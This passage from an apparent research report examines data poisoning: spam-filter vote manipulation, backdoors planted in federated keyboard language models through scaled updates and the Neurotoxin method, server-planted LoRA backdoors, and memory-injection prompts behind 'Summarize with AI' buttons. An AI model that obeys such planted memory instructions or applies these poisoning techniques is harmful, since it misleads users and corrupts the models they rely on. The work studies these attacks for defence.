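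Earlier evidence also suggests that spammers mostly used tactics that did not alter the training data. Conversable Economist mentions misspellings such as "VIagrA" and the use of many web addresses that all lead to one sales page. Ramachandran found spammers checking which of their machines were on blacklists and sending from hijacked blocks of internet addresses. Of the tactics listed in his thesis, only false votes tamper with the training data. Mason said in 2008 that he had not seen spammers use word poisoning.

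Whether evasion or poisoning was more common depends on what we count. Every disguised spam message is an act of evasion, so evasion is far more common by number of attempts. A poisoning campaign might involve a million accounts and still count as one attack. If we measure how much of the feedback came from attackers, poisoning looks common based on the 63% figure, at least among "not spam" votes in one webmail system in 2009. Few groups seem to have poisoned filters, but they could supply a large share of the labels when labels were scarce.

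The field reports described here are from 2018 or earlier and concern email, app stores and antivirus software. They can't be used to estimate how often fraudsters have poisoned the filters that screen card payments, or how the balance between attackers and defenders has changed since.

### Why bother with poisoning at all?

A spammer can test a disguised message within minutes by sending it to his own account and checking whether it reaches the inbox. If he tries to poison the filter with false labels instead, he has to wait until it retrains, and even then he can't easily tell whether the labels had any effect or the provider discarded them. Disguise was also sold with a warranty, so few people had reason to choose poisoning.

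Poisoning can also require a large number of messages. In Kaspersky's test, DeepQuarantine began to hold back the victim company's mail reliably only when more than 5% of the training messages were poisoned. Securelist points out that with 100 million training messages, the attacker would have to send over 5 million, which monitoring would probably detect. A simple backdoor needed only 0.1%, or 100,000 messages. It used a date in the fake headers to make the filter misjudge the company's mail only on that date. But to plan this, an attacker would have to know which headers the model uses and where its training labels come from.

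False votes avoided most of these drawbacks, which may be why they are the form of poisoning that turned up in practice. Honest votes are far fewer than messages, so fewer false ones are needed to outweigh them. Spammers already had accounts to vote from, because they had broken into them to send mail. The benefit also went largely to the spammer responsible, since a vote for his own message helped to keep his own sending address in use. The word poisoning that Stern and colleagues had tested lacked this last advantage.

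Other cases may have gone unpublished. Operators have good reason to keep quiet, and Bursztein advised them to give attackers as little information as possible. The Gmail attempts became public in a conference talk and a blog post about defenses. AVG and Microsoft described a campaign against them without saying who was behind it. Operators can also miss attacks. In Securelist's account, the poisoned versions of DeepQuarantine scored practically the same as the clean one on the standard accuracy measures.

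The published record probably understates quiet attacks on particular victims more than broad attempts to let spam through. Users complain when poisoning lets a flood of spam into their inboxes, but if it makes one company's mail disappear, the recipients don't know they are missing anything.

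## What reduced email spam more: filters, or pressure on spammers' banks and servers?

Spammers who disguised their mail or cast false votes were mostly trying to sell something. They needed computers to send the mail, a website, and a bank to take card payments. Some researchers have argued that the bank is the most vulnerable of the three. If closing accounts and seizing servers reduced spam more than classifiers did, filters have received too much credit, and a language model operator who cannot put similar pressure on attackers should expect a harder time than the history of filters suggests.

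### What 350 million messages earned

In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues estimated a spammer's income by infiltrating Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers that sends spam on command). They ran eight machines that relayed orders inside the botnet and changed the links in outgoing spam to point to a copy of the advertised pharmacy's website. Visitors could fill a shopping cart there, but the checkout page returned an error before anyone entered card details. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale.

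| Stage | Number | Rate from the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | about 1 in 4 |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | about 1 in 7,900 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | about 1 in 376 |

The 28 orders came to $2,731.88 over 26 days. That is one sale for every 12.4 million messages, or $7.86 in sales per million. Spammers usually advertised other people's shops for a commission, which Kanich and colleagues put at about half. The spammer's profit per million messages is therefore

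1,000,000 × *r* × *p* × *k* − *c*,

where *r* is the share of messages that lead to a sale, *p* the average order ($97.57), *k* the commission (0.5) and *c* the cost of sending a million messages. With Storm's numbers, this comes to $3.93 − *c*.

Hiring someone to send the spam cost a bit under $80 per million messages, so a spammer who paid that price would have lost about $76 per million. The price would have had to be 20 times lower for the spammer to break even. The Storm botnet kept sending pharmacy spam anyway. Kanich and colleagues suspected that its owners were advertising on their own behalf, in which case their main expense was the labor of two or three good programmers.

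The fall in delivery or sales needed to wipe out the profit depends on what the owners paid to send messages, which is unknown. If a million messages cost them $3 to send, a 24% fall would have been enough, but if they cost $1, it would have taken a 75% fall. We can also treat the programmers as a fixed cost. Kanich and colleagues estimated that the whole botnet brought in $3.5 million of pharmacy sales a year, half of which would go to the spammer. If three programmers cost $150,000 each, the business would still have broken even after losing 74% of its sales.

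Kanich and colleagues thought that spammers' profit margin might be thin enough to make them vulnerable to new defenses. That holds for spammers who rented a botnet, but by the study's figures, a botnet's owner could still have made a comfortable profit. The figures are also rough. They rest on only 28 sales, so the true sales rate could easily be a third lower or 45% higher, and the annual estimate assumes that the 1.5% of the botnet they observed was typical.

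### Three banks behind most of the spam

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, bought goods from shops advertised in spam to find out who processed the payments. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam in 2010 and visited a large sample of the sites. They matched the sites selling drugs, imitation luxury goods and pirated software to 45 affiliate programs, which run the shops, take payment and arrange shipping, while independent spammers bring in customers for a commission. The researchers attempted 120 purchases, each with its own prepaid Visa card. For 76 of them, the card issuer told the researchers which bank had requested the money.

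One of their examples began on October 27, when the Grum botnet sent an advertisement for Viagra with a link to a Russian web address. A server in China directed the browser to a machine in Brazil, which supplied the shop's pages, and a machine in Turkey took the card details. The money went to Azerigazbank in Baku, and ten days later a package arrived from Chennai.

In a study by Levchenko and colleagues, three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St. Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods. The researchers had no sales figures, so they weighted this percentage by the amount of spam that advertised each program. They also assumed that every shop in a program used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the purchases they made.

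Concentration matters only if the spammer can't easily find a replacement. Domain registration was concentrated too, and one Russian company registered almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains, but a new domain could cost less than a dollar. Spammers could also choose from thousands of hosting companies. But a new merchant account took days or weeks to set up, and Levchenko and colleagues found no provider that would open one in under five days. They proposed that American card issuers refuse certain kinds of payment to the banks that served spammers. Investigators could update a blacklist of those banks with a few test purchases, faster than a shop could find another bank.

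### What happened when the accounts closed

Brand owners and card networks soon tried something similar. In 2011 Visa classified online pharmacies as high-risk merchants and increased its fines. Brand owners could now buy a counterfeit product, report the shop, and have the card network identify the bank behind it. The bank then had to act against the merchant or risk a fine. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) draws on more than two years of orders placed with 40 pharmacy and software programs, and on data about roughly 170 complaints.

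A merchant account usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers checked what happened to their next order from the same program, and compared those results with accounts that had gone out of use without any complaint:

| Next order from the program | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
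| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints drove programs to other banks, but the share that stopped taking orders was hardly any higher after a complaint. It rose from 18% to 38% among software programs, though the second figure is only 6 of 16 accounts, and it was slightly lower among pharmacies. Moving was still expensive, because banks commonly held back 10% of a high-risk merchant's revenue for three to six months. A program that had to leave would probably lose that money, which in many cases exceeded $1 million.

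The strongest evidence that such pressure could close a business comes from pirated software. One big software maker complained about all the affiliate programs selling pirated copies and pursued each new bank account they opened. In late November 2011, a program called OEMPay told its spammers to stop sending customers while it looked for another bank. Someone soon wrote on a Russian-language forum that all such programs had closed, but two had survived by dropping that company's products, which left it without grounds to complain.

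Pharmacies were more profitable and harder to stop. Many began to label their sales as cosmetics or groceries. The share of pharmacy transactions with a false label rose from about 10% in 2010 to nearly 70% in the last two months of the study. Some pharmacies replaced brand-name drugs with generic ones to avoid trademark complaints. Others tried to keep out investigators by asking new customers for photo identification, which drove away real customers. One spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through.

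McCoy and colleagues described reliable banking as scarce and fragile, which fits the software case well. But the programs they followed used 30 banks in all. By early 2011, Azerigazbank and the Latvian bank in the earlier study had lost most of this business to banks elsewhere, including in Mauritius, Georgia and China. The researchers also measured merchant accounts rather than email. Affiliates advertised through search results as well as email, and a spammer who lost one program could work for another, so we can't tell how much the pressure on banks reduced the spam people received.

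### McColo and Rustock

The effect of cutting off servers was much easier to see. On November 11, 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a hosting company in California. McColo's customers included the controllers of Srizbi, Mega-D and Rustock, three of the biggest spam botnets, according to eWeek's *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover*. The hijacked computers still worked but no longer received commands.

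Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008) reported that spam, as measured by the security company IronPort, fell more than 40% immediately after the hosting service McColo went offline. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of addresses that send spam, saw about 60% fewer delivery attempts. When McColo briefly got back online through another provider, its bots started sending spam again.

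Spamhaus estimated that spam fell to about 40% of its earlier volume just after the McColo shutdown. The fall lasted about four months. Hines (2009), in the eWeek article *Google*, reported that Google's Postini division had seen spam return to its earlier volume by the second half of March. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) also found that the volume had recovered, even though there were fewer spammers. Botnet owners had learned from the shutdown too, and InternetNews' *Report Says Spam Arms Race Escalating* described new botnets designed to survive the loss of a host. Mega-D, one of McColo's former customers, was at one point sending 40% of all spam.

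Rustock also came back. In the autumn of 2010, Levchenko and colleagues collected 141.6 million web addresses from its spam, containing 13.6 million different domains. Most were junk that the operators had inserted to clog the blacklists defenders compile from spam. This was also a form of poisoning, although it targeted a list rather than a trained model. Rustock's spam stopped in March 2011, when Microsoft obtained a court order and seized the botnet's control servers with the help of US marshals.

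### The case for filters

McColo's shutdown also showed how much of its spam had never reached anyone. In *McColo and SPAM*, Bergman (2008) wrote that his mail system had been receiving over 200,000 messages a day and accepting about 1,000. After the shutdown, it received 50,000 a day and still accepted about 1,000, so his users would hardly have noticed the drop.

Bergman's figures come from a single system, but they agree with what others saw. Reported falls in spam ranged from 5% to 90%, and Spamhaus attributed the low figures to people who counted their spam after blocklists had removed much of it. Clayton's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* confirmed the drop at a British internet provider. Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) explained that the benefit depended on the recipient's detection method, and that some methods became less effective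 after the shutdown. McColo's customers had apparently been sending a lot of mail that was easy to block.

Filters also helped keep spammers' income low. When Kanich and colleagues added test accounts to Storm's mailing lists, Gmail let about one in 14,600 of the pharmacy messages into the inbox, Yahoo let in one in 58,000, and Hotmail let in none. A spammer paying $80 per million messages needed a yield only 20 times higher to break even. If the large mail providers had delivered most of this spam to inboxes, hiring a botnet would probably have been profitable, at least until people learned to ignore the advertisements. Spammers could then have absorbed the loss of a bank account for a few weeks more easily.

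However, filters may have increased the amount of spam sent. Kanich and colleagues pointed out that blocklists drove spammers to build botnets, and content filters led them to vary their messages and send more. The answer therefore depends on what we count. Filters did the most to reduce the spam that people saw. The McColo takedown reduced the spam sent, but only for a few months. Pressure on banks shut down much of the trade in pirated software and made business harder for pharmacies, but its effect on the volume of email is unknown. This evidence doesn't establish that pressure on banks decided the contest.

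### Sender authentication and spam today

Mail providers have since made it harder to send mail under a false name. The basic email protocol, which dates from 1982, lets senders write whatever they like in the "From" line. Three later standards address this. With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature. DMARC checks that the domain in the "From" line matches one that passed either test, and lets the domain's owner tell receivers what to do with mail that fails.

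The email protocol makes these standards optional, as the textbook chapter *Spam and Online Fraud* says, but Gmail and Yahoo have required bulk senders to use all three since February 2024. Gmail applies the rule to anyone who sends its users about 5,000 or more messages a day, and expects senders to keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for its consumer mail services in 2025.

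Authentication shows which domain sent a message, but not whether the sender is honest. A spammer can register a cheap domain and authenticate it correctly, or send from a hijacked account at a reputable provider. Authentication mainly helps filters assign each domain a reputation and apply it only to messages that really come from there. The rules therefore make filters more effective, and the limit on complaints still depends on users reporting spam.

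The amount of spam people send has clearly not collapsed. *Spam and Online Fraud* puts spam at 45.6% of the hundreds of billions of emails sent each day, which implies about 100 billion spam messages or more. Kanich and colleagues cited an estimate of over 120 billion a day in 2008. These figures are too imprecise to show whether the amount has risen or fallen since then.

Much of the abuse now happens outside email and doesn't involve a shop. Facebook removed 730 million pieces of spam in three months of 2024. In romance scams, a fraudster builds an online relationship with the victim and then asks for money. The median loss in the United States was $2,000 in 2023, about 40 times the commission on one of Storm's pharmacy orders, though each victim takes far more work. If victims send money directly, there is no merchant account to close. This shows that online fraud could thrive without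 the banks that researchers had identified, though it doesn't prove that pharmacy spammers became romance scammers.

### What would be the equivalent for language models?

Someone who manipulates a language model through its users' feedback may also depend on suppliers. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, describes an underground economy in which criminals buy the parts of an operation from specialists, each of whom is a possible target for pressure.

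Accounts are the most obvious thing to make scarce, because false feedback has little effect unless it seems to come from many people. There is an established market for them. *Dirty Jobs*, by Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues, examined over seven years of job postings on Freelancer.com and found people hiring workers to create accounts. Google (2015) reported that it had made its own accounts 30–40% more expensive on the black market by studying how sellers registered them in bulk. That increase could ruin a spammer with a thin margin whose main expense was accounts, but it would hardly affect a well-funded attacker. Companies that charge for access to a model have one advantage over free email services because they can check each paying account's payment method, though stolen cards would weaken that advantage.

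Companies could also go after people who sell manipulation as a service. These sellers have to advertise, so investigators can find them and place test orders. Cutting off their income would be harder. The card networks had power over spam-advertised shops because ordinary Western shoppers pay by card. But affiliate programs paid their spammers through services such as WebMoney, and a firm that hires someone to manipulate a model could also pay without using a card, for example in cryptocurrency.

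The closest match to the spam case is a shop whose products a manipulated model recommends. An investigator could ask the model for advice, buy what it suggests and trace the bank that handles the payment, much as Levchenko and colleagues did with goods advertised in spam. But the spammer puts the link in a spam message, whereas a model may recommend a shop because the shop is good. A rival may also have arranged the recommendation to get the shop punished, just as attackers have bought fake popularity for other people's content. Card networks also had clear grounds to act against counterfeit goods and illegal drug sales, but a manipulated recommendation for a legal product may not break their rules.

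A government that uses propaganda to shift a model's answers about a war, or a company that sabotages a rival's coding assistant, doesn't need to sell anything. The revenue term in the profit formula above disappears, and the attacker can continue for as long as the result seems worth the cost. Stock spam was a partial precedent in email. Senders promoted a little-traded share so that they could sell at a higher price. Victims bought through their own brokers, so there was no shop to close, though the trades left a record. Defenders against propaganda and sabotage can still try to cut off the attacker's accounts, computers and hired help, but there is no merchant's bank to pressure.

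## What has learning on users' phones shown about poisoning?

Phone keyboards are a closer precedent for chat models than spam filters are. Many keyboards use a small language model to suggest the next word, and what users type is good training data for it. Google first tried training on that typing in 2017 in Gboard, its Android keyboard, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). It used federated learning, which keeps the text on each phone and sends back only changes to the model's weights.

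The models are tiny by current standards. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes models with between 2.4 and 6.4 million weights, and Google trains separate ones for different languages and regions. But they learn from millions of strangers, any of whom might be hostile, and researchers have argued for years about how much harm an attacker with a few phones could do.

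### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks a random group of *m* phones and sends them the current weights, G. Each phone trains the model a little further on its own text and returns the difference between its new weights and the old ones, Δ. The server averages the differences and adds the result to the shared model:

G_new = G + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_m) / *m*.

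The server may also multiply the average by a step size, which the formula leaves out. The next round begins with the new weights and a different group of phones. In Gboard, a phone takes part only under certain conditions, such as when it is charging and has an unmetered connection. Xu and colleagues required at least 6,500 updates in each round, and a model typically goes through several thousand rounds before Google tests and releases it.

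### How one phone can replace the model

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that one phone in a thousand can have more than a thousandth of the influence, even with averaging, if the server accepts whatever numbers a phone sends.

Suppose an attacker has altered the software on one phone and wants the shared model to become X, a copy of G with some extra training on a planted sentence. Late in training, the honest phones' differences point in many directions and roughly cancel out. The attacker therefore sends

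Δ = *m*(X − G).

The server divides the multiplied change by *m*, so the new model is approximately G + (X − G), which is X. With 1,000 phones in the round, the attacker only has to multiply the change by 1,000. Bagdasaryan and colleagues called this attack model replacement.

The experiment used a month of Reddit posts, treating each of 83,293 users as a phone and picking 100 for every round of training. The attacker wanted the model to finish a particular sentence with a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is" or "Bing" after "search online using". This is a backdoor that an ordinary user might trigger by chance while typing. A single update from one participant immediately raised the attacker's success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on ordinary text. The attacker could also plant ten sentences at once, with at least 90% success on each.

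Bagdasaryan and colleagues then let the attacker control several participants and measured the average success rate over 100 rounds. An attacker who controlled the updates themselves needed only eight of about 80,000 participants to reach 50%. An attacker who left the phones' software alone and only changed the text they trained on needed at least 50 times as many. The paper's introduction gives that number as 400 participants, but its results give it as 2.5%, or about 2,000.

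Planted sentences that began with a common phrase tended to fade sooner. About 94% of this model's weights represented individual words, and each participant changed only the weights for words in its own posts, so the weights for a word few people used stayed as the attacker had set them. Rare words were also the most vulnerable to the dictionary attack on SpamBayes.

### What clipping and noise can do

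The server can defend itself by limiting the size of each update. If we treat an update as a long list of numbers, its length is the square root of the sum of their squares. Clipping shrinks any update longer than a limit S to length S and leaves its direction unchanged:

clipped Δ = Δ × min(1, S / length of Δ).

One phone among *m* can then shift the average by at most S/*m*, and *k* phones pushing in the same direction can shift it by at most *k*S/*m*.

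Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted "pasta from Astoria is delicious" with an update that had a length of 53.3 after they multiplied it by 80, so the underlying change to the model was about 0.67 long. With *m* = 1,000 and no clipping, one phone could make that change in a single round by sending an update about 670 long. With S = 15, one phone could shift the model by only 0.015, so the attacker would need about 45 phones in the same round, or 45 rounds with one phone if honest updates did not undo any of the change in between. This rough estimate fits their experiment with 1,000 participants, in which the attack still worked on some sentences when the attacker controlled at least 50 participants. Clipping limits low enough to stop the attack, combined with a lot of random noise, made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary words.

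Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), most of them Google researchers, reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* They trained a model on digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with 30 participants in each round. The attacker tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s, while honest participants could hold correctly labeled examples of the same digits. Even with an attacker in every round, limiting the length of each participant's update to 3 stopped the attack and barely affected overall accuracy, since most honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 5 did not stop the attack by itself, but adding a little noise to the weights weakened it further. The attack also worked less well when fewer than 1% of participants were compromised.

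Text has proved harder to defend than digits. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the test on Reddit comments and found that three planted behaviors still worked 60–70% of the time after clipping. Adding noise lowered the rates for two of them only to 57% and 55%. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) found that an attack confined to the weights of rare words ended up almost as successful with clipping as without it. Clipping limits how much a phone can change the whole model, and planting a behavior tied to a rare phrase may not require a large change.

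### How many phones could an attacker control?

Many published attacks assumed the attacker controlled 20–50% of the participants. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that for Gboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. The researchers considered 0.1% of participants a realistic upper limit for an attacker who only changes the data on phones, and 0.01% for one who breaks into the software and writes the model updates directly.

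They tested indiscriminate attacks on a model's accuracy, using two image datasets and one of shopping records. With those shares and no defense beyond averaging, the model still learned. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the lost accuracy. On handwritten characters, the direct attack lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points according to the introduction and by about 2 according to the detailed results. Clipping reduced the loss to 1 point or less on all three datasets, and more elaborate defenses did no better. A cap on how much data each participant could contribute was highly effective against attackers who changed only the data.

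Part of the protection came from the low chance of picking a compromised participant. The simulated server picked at most 50 participants a round, so if 0.01% were compromised, it would pick one about every 200 rounds. Gboard's rounds are much larger. If the same share of phones were compromised, a round of 6,500 would include at least one about half the time, so protection would depend more on clipping.

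The cost of an attack also depends on which model the attacker targets. Shejwalkar and colleagues priced a phone at about $25, so 0.01% of Gboard's billion installations would cost $2.5 million, plus the cost of engineers to break into the phones and keep up with Google's software changes. But Xu and colleagues estimated that between 0.8 million and 16.6 million phones trained each model. In the smallest group, 0.01% is 80 phones, or $2,000 worth, so the model for a small language could be a much cheaper target.

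The disagreement with Bagdasaryan and colleagues is narrower than it looks. They planted a sentence using eight of 80,000 participants, also 0.01%, but nobody clipped the updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test planted sentences. Sun and colleagues tested a targeted attack with clipping, but the smallest share they gave the attacker was 0.33%. The published tests therefore don't settle whether 0.01% of phones could plant a rare phrase in a keyboard model that clips updates properly.

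### Privacy hides the poisoned update

A server might inspect updates for poisoning, but an update can reveal what someone typed. *Two Models are Better than One* (2022) showed how to recover words from an update to a model like Gboard's. The weights in the last layer show which words the phone trained on, and someone with the update can then use the phone's version of the model to predict their order.

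Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates to the server. Training works as before because the server needs only the sum to compute the average. But the server can no longer check for unusual updates, and if someone later discovers a planted sentence, the server cannot trace which phone sent it.

Secure aggregation also makes clipping harder to enforce. In the system that Xu and colleagues describe, the phone clips its own update before sending it and runs the timer that limits how often it takes part. An attacker who controls the software could bypass both. Sun and colleagues suggested range proofs, which show that a hidden number lies within certain bounds without revealing it, but in 2019 researchers were still looking for an efficient way to use them with secure aggregation.

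Giving up secure aggregation wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. People write in very different ways, so honest updates vary widely, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their attack model to look normal as well as to produce the planted word. They also tried a defense called Krum, which chooses the update closest to the others instead of averaging them all, but it made the attack easier. An attacker who controlled a tiny fraction of the 1,000 participants could submit several models close to the current one, and had a high probability of getting one chosen.

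### How long a planted sentence lasted

Honest phones keep training the model after an attacker leaves, and this gradually erases what the attacker planted. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that slows this erasure. The attacker uses the previous round's update to see which weights the honest phones changed most, then plants the behavior using only the other weights, which later honest updates are less likely to overwrite.

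They measured how many rounds passed before the planted behavior worked less than half the time. All the tests below used Reddit text and clipping, with one compromised phone in each round that the attacker joined:

| Test | Ordinary attack | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Main example, 10 phones a round | 11 rounds | 67 rounds |
| Trigger of a single common word | 32 | 122 |
| Three-word trigger, no added noise | 17 | 70 |
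| Three-word trigger, a little added noise | 13 | 41 |
| Three-word trigger, 100 phones a round | 56 | 154 |

In the last test, only 150 of 300,000 updates came from compromised phones. The number of rounds the attacker stayed also varied between tests, so the rows are not directly comparable. In each row, though, Neurotoxin lasted more than twice as long as the ordinary attack.

Even 154 rounds is a short time in a training run of several thousand. An attack that stopped halfway through would probably have no effect on the released model, but one that began near the end could still succeed, because users receive the final weights. Zhang and colleagues thought the method was simple enough that attackers might already have found and used it, but they gave no example of a real attack on a keyboard.

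### What Google's keyboard does now

Google designed its published defenses for Gboard mainly to protect privacy. Xu and colleagues reported that by 2023 all of Gboard's neural next-word models had a formal guarantee of differential privacy, which means that training would be almost as likely to produce the same model if any one person's data had been left out. The guarantee comes from clipping and random noise, which prevent any one phone from having much effect on the model. This protects honest users' privacy and also limits attackers.

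The British English model was trained with a clipping limit of 5 and 6,500 phones a round, so a phone that followed the rules could shift the average by less than 0.0008. The noise had a standard deviation of 35, seven times the clipping limit. For the Spanish model, the timer kept at least 313 rounds between one phone's contributions, which limited each phone to about ten contributions in 3,000 rounds. Google had used secure aggregation much less often, for two of more than twenty models.

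Google also reduced how much the models had to learn from phones. Xu and colleagues needed about 1,000 fewer federated rounds when they first trained on public web text, which also gave attackers about 1,000 fewer chances to take part. In *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024) improved this first stage by having a large language model write text that resembled phone messages. This produced relative accuracy gains of 19.0% and 22.8% on real Gboard data, compared with pre-training on a standard public dataset. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) described synthetic text as useful for both small and large models in the keyboard.

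More recently, Google has turned to trusted execution environments, protected hardware on the server that runs only approved programs and keeps the raw data from everyone else. InfoQ (2025) reported that Gboard used them to discover new words in over 900 languages. That system counts words and doesn't train a model, but Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* says that the broader framework also works for machine learning. Such hardware could in principle ease the conflict between privacy and inspection, since an approved program could check the length of each update without showing the update to anyone. Google presents the technology as a privacy measure, so this use is still only a possibility.

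### Larger models and scattered poison

Researchers now apply federated learning to models of the size used in chatbots. Sending billions of weights back and forth would be slow, so participants usually leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on called a LoRA module. *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes a training cycle in which the server averages these modules instead of whole models.

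The same work concerns poison scattered through the data of honest participants, which clipping does little to stop. The participants might, for instance, have copied it from a public source without noticing. Their software works correctly and their updates look normal, but many of those updates push the model slightly in the same direction. In the earlier formula, S/*m* is still small, but *k* is large. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites a study by Zhao and colleagues in which poison made up less than 10% of the data and the backdoor worked more than 85% of the time. Existing defenses are designed to detect malicious participants, so they missed the poison in honest participants' data.

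The company running the server could also be the attacker. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), the server planted backdoors in question-answering models with about 8 billion weights, and their ordinary answers were almost indistinguishable in quality from those of clean models. In October 2026, *FedGraph* (2026) still called backdoors in federated fine-tuning "underexplored", and a hostile share as high as 10% is too large to show much about what a few hostile users could do.

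### Which lessons apply to chat models?

Model replacement would not work against a chat model trained in a company's own data center. Users supply conversations, clicks and edits, but the company computes the change to the weights, so nobody outside can multiply an update by 1,000. A malicious user of a chat model is most like an attacker who alters only the data on phones, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this attacker needed at least 50 times as many participants as one using model replacement. A chat company can also inspect its training data, subject to its privacy promises, and trace a suspicious example to an account, both of which secure aggregation would prevent.

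A company can apply the idea behind clipping by capping how much any account contributes to an update, much as Meta capped each character's share of its sample. Heavy noise would be harder to copy. Gboard can tolerate it because thousands of phones contribute to every round, and Xu and colleagues found that accuracy held up when they increased the noise and the number of phones together. With that much noise, a model tuned on far fewer ratings would probably lose too much of the useful signal.

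Rare subjects are likely to be a weak point in chat models too, because few honest users will supply examples that contradict the attacker's. A test of average quality could easily miss the damage, as it did with the planted sentences. Training on honest users' data might eventually erase the damage, but the number of rounds this took in a small keyboard model can't be used to predict how many a large, centrally trained model would need.

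Of the findings from the phone research, the estimates of how many participants an attacker could control transfer least well to chat services. Shejwalkar and colleagues based them on the difficulty of running compromised phones and assumed that the service already kept out fake accounts. They argued that a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before deploying federated learning. An attacker on a chat service needs accounts but not phones, and the vote-gaming study at the webmail provider flagged 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised. Capping each account's influence offers little protection against an attacker who can use that many accounts.

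## Who would want to manipulate a language model that learns from use?

Several kinds of people would benefit from changing what a popular language model tells its users, and some of them are already trying. Most documented attempts change what the model reads while it answers, such as a web page it finds by searching or a note in a user's stored memory, and leave its weights unchanged. These cases show who has a motive and how much effort they will make, but they are only indirect evidence about attacks on learning after deployment.

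### Sellers who want recommendations

The best-documented group is ordinary businesses. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts that tried to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 real companies, rather than from hackers or scammers. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one of them sold security products.

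The method starts with a "Summarize with AI" button on the company's website or a similar link in an email. Clicking it opens the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant follows the instruction, it saves it as though the user had asked for it, and this memory can influence later answers about what to buy or whom to believe. The most aggressive prompts included whole paragraphs of advertising copy for the assistant to save.

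This costs almost nothing, because a free software package called CiteMET supplies the code for the buttons, and website plugins do the same job. Their makers advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". SEO, or search engine optimization, means getting a website placed higher in search results.

Microsoft counted attempts and did not report how many people clicked or how many later recommendations changed. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and some of the tricks had already stopped working. A link that works affects only the person who clicked it. But the count covers only links seen in email, so it probably missed many buttons on websites.

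A seller can also publish a web page. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. They almost certainly found the article by searching, not through training as the post's title suggests, because a day is too short for a company to train and release a new model on freshly collected web text. The test was also easy, because nobody else had written about the subject.

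Germain, the BBC journalist, found companies doing similar things for money. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes AI answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study the company had put online, and AI financial advice that came from sponsored content.

None of these sellers needed to influence training. But a company that already pays someone to get its name into AI answers could easily ask them to also click thumbs-up whenever the model recommends its product, and this would look like another marketing expense.

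### States and political campaigners

The most discussed political case is the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. They tested ten leading chatbots on false stories from the network, and the chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder, the test used 15 stories, and the chatbots debunked the claim in 48.2% of answers and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%.

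There is some evidence that the network's articles are meant for machines. One of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, and John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His speech shows that officials had heard of the idea, but it doesn't show that the network's owners had adopted it. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by the researchers who named the practice "LLM grooming", refers only to a "potential intent".

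*LLMs grooming or data voids* (2025) found much less of a problem. The study put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 on one day in April 2025, asking each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the site to back up the claim.

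Nearly all the citations came from questions about details that mainstream news had not covered, such as supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers argued that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations for all kinds of questions. They attributed the pattern to data voids, subjects that reliable sources cover so little that a search mostly finds unreliable ones.

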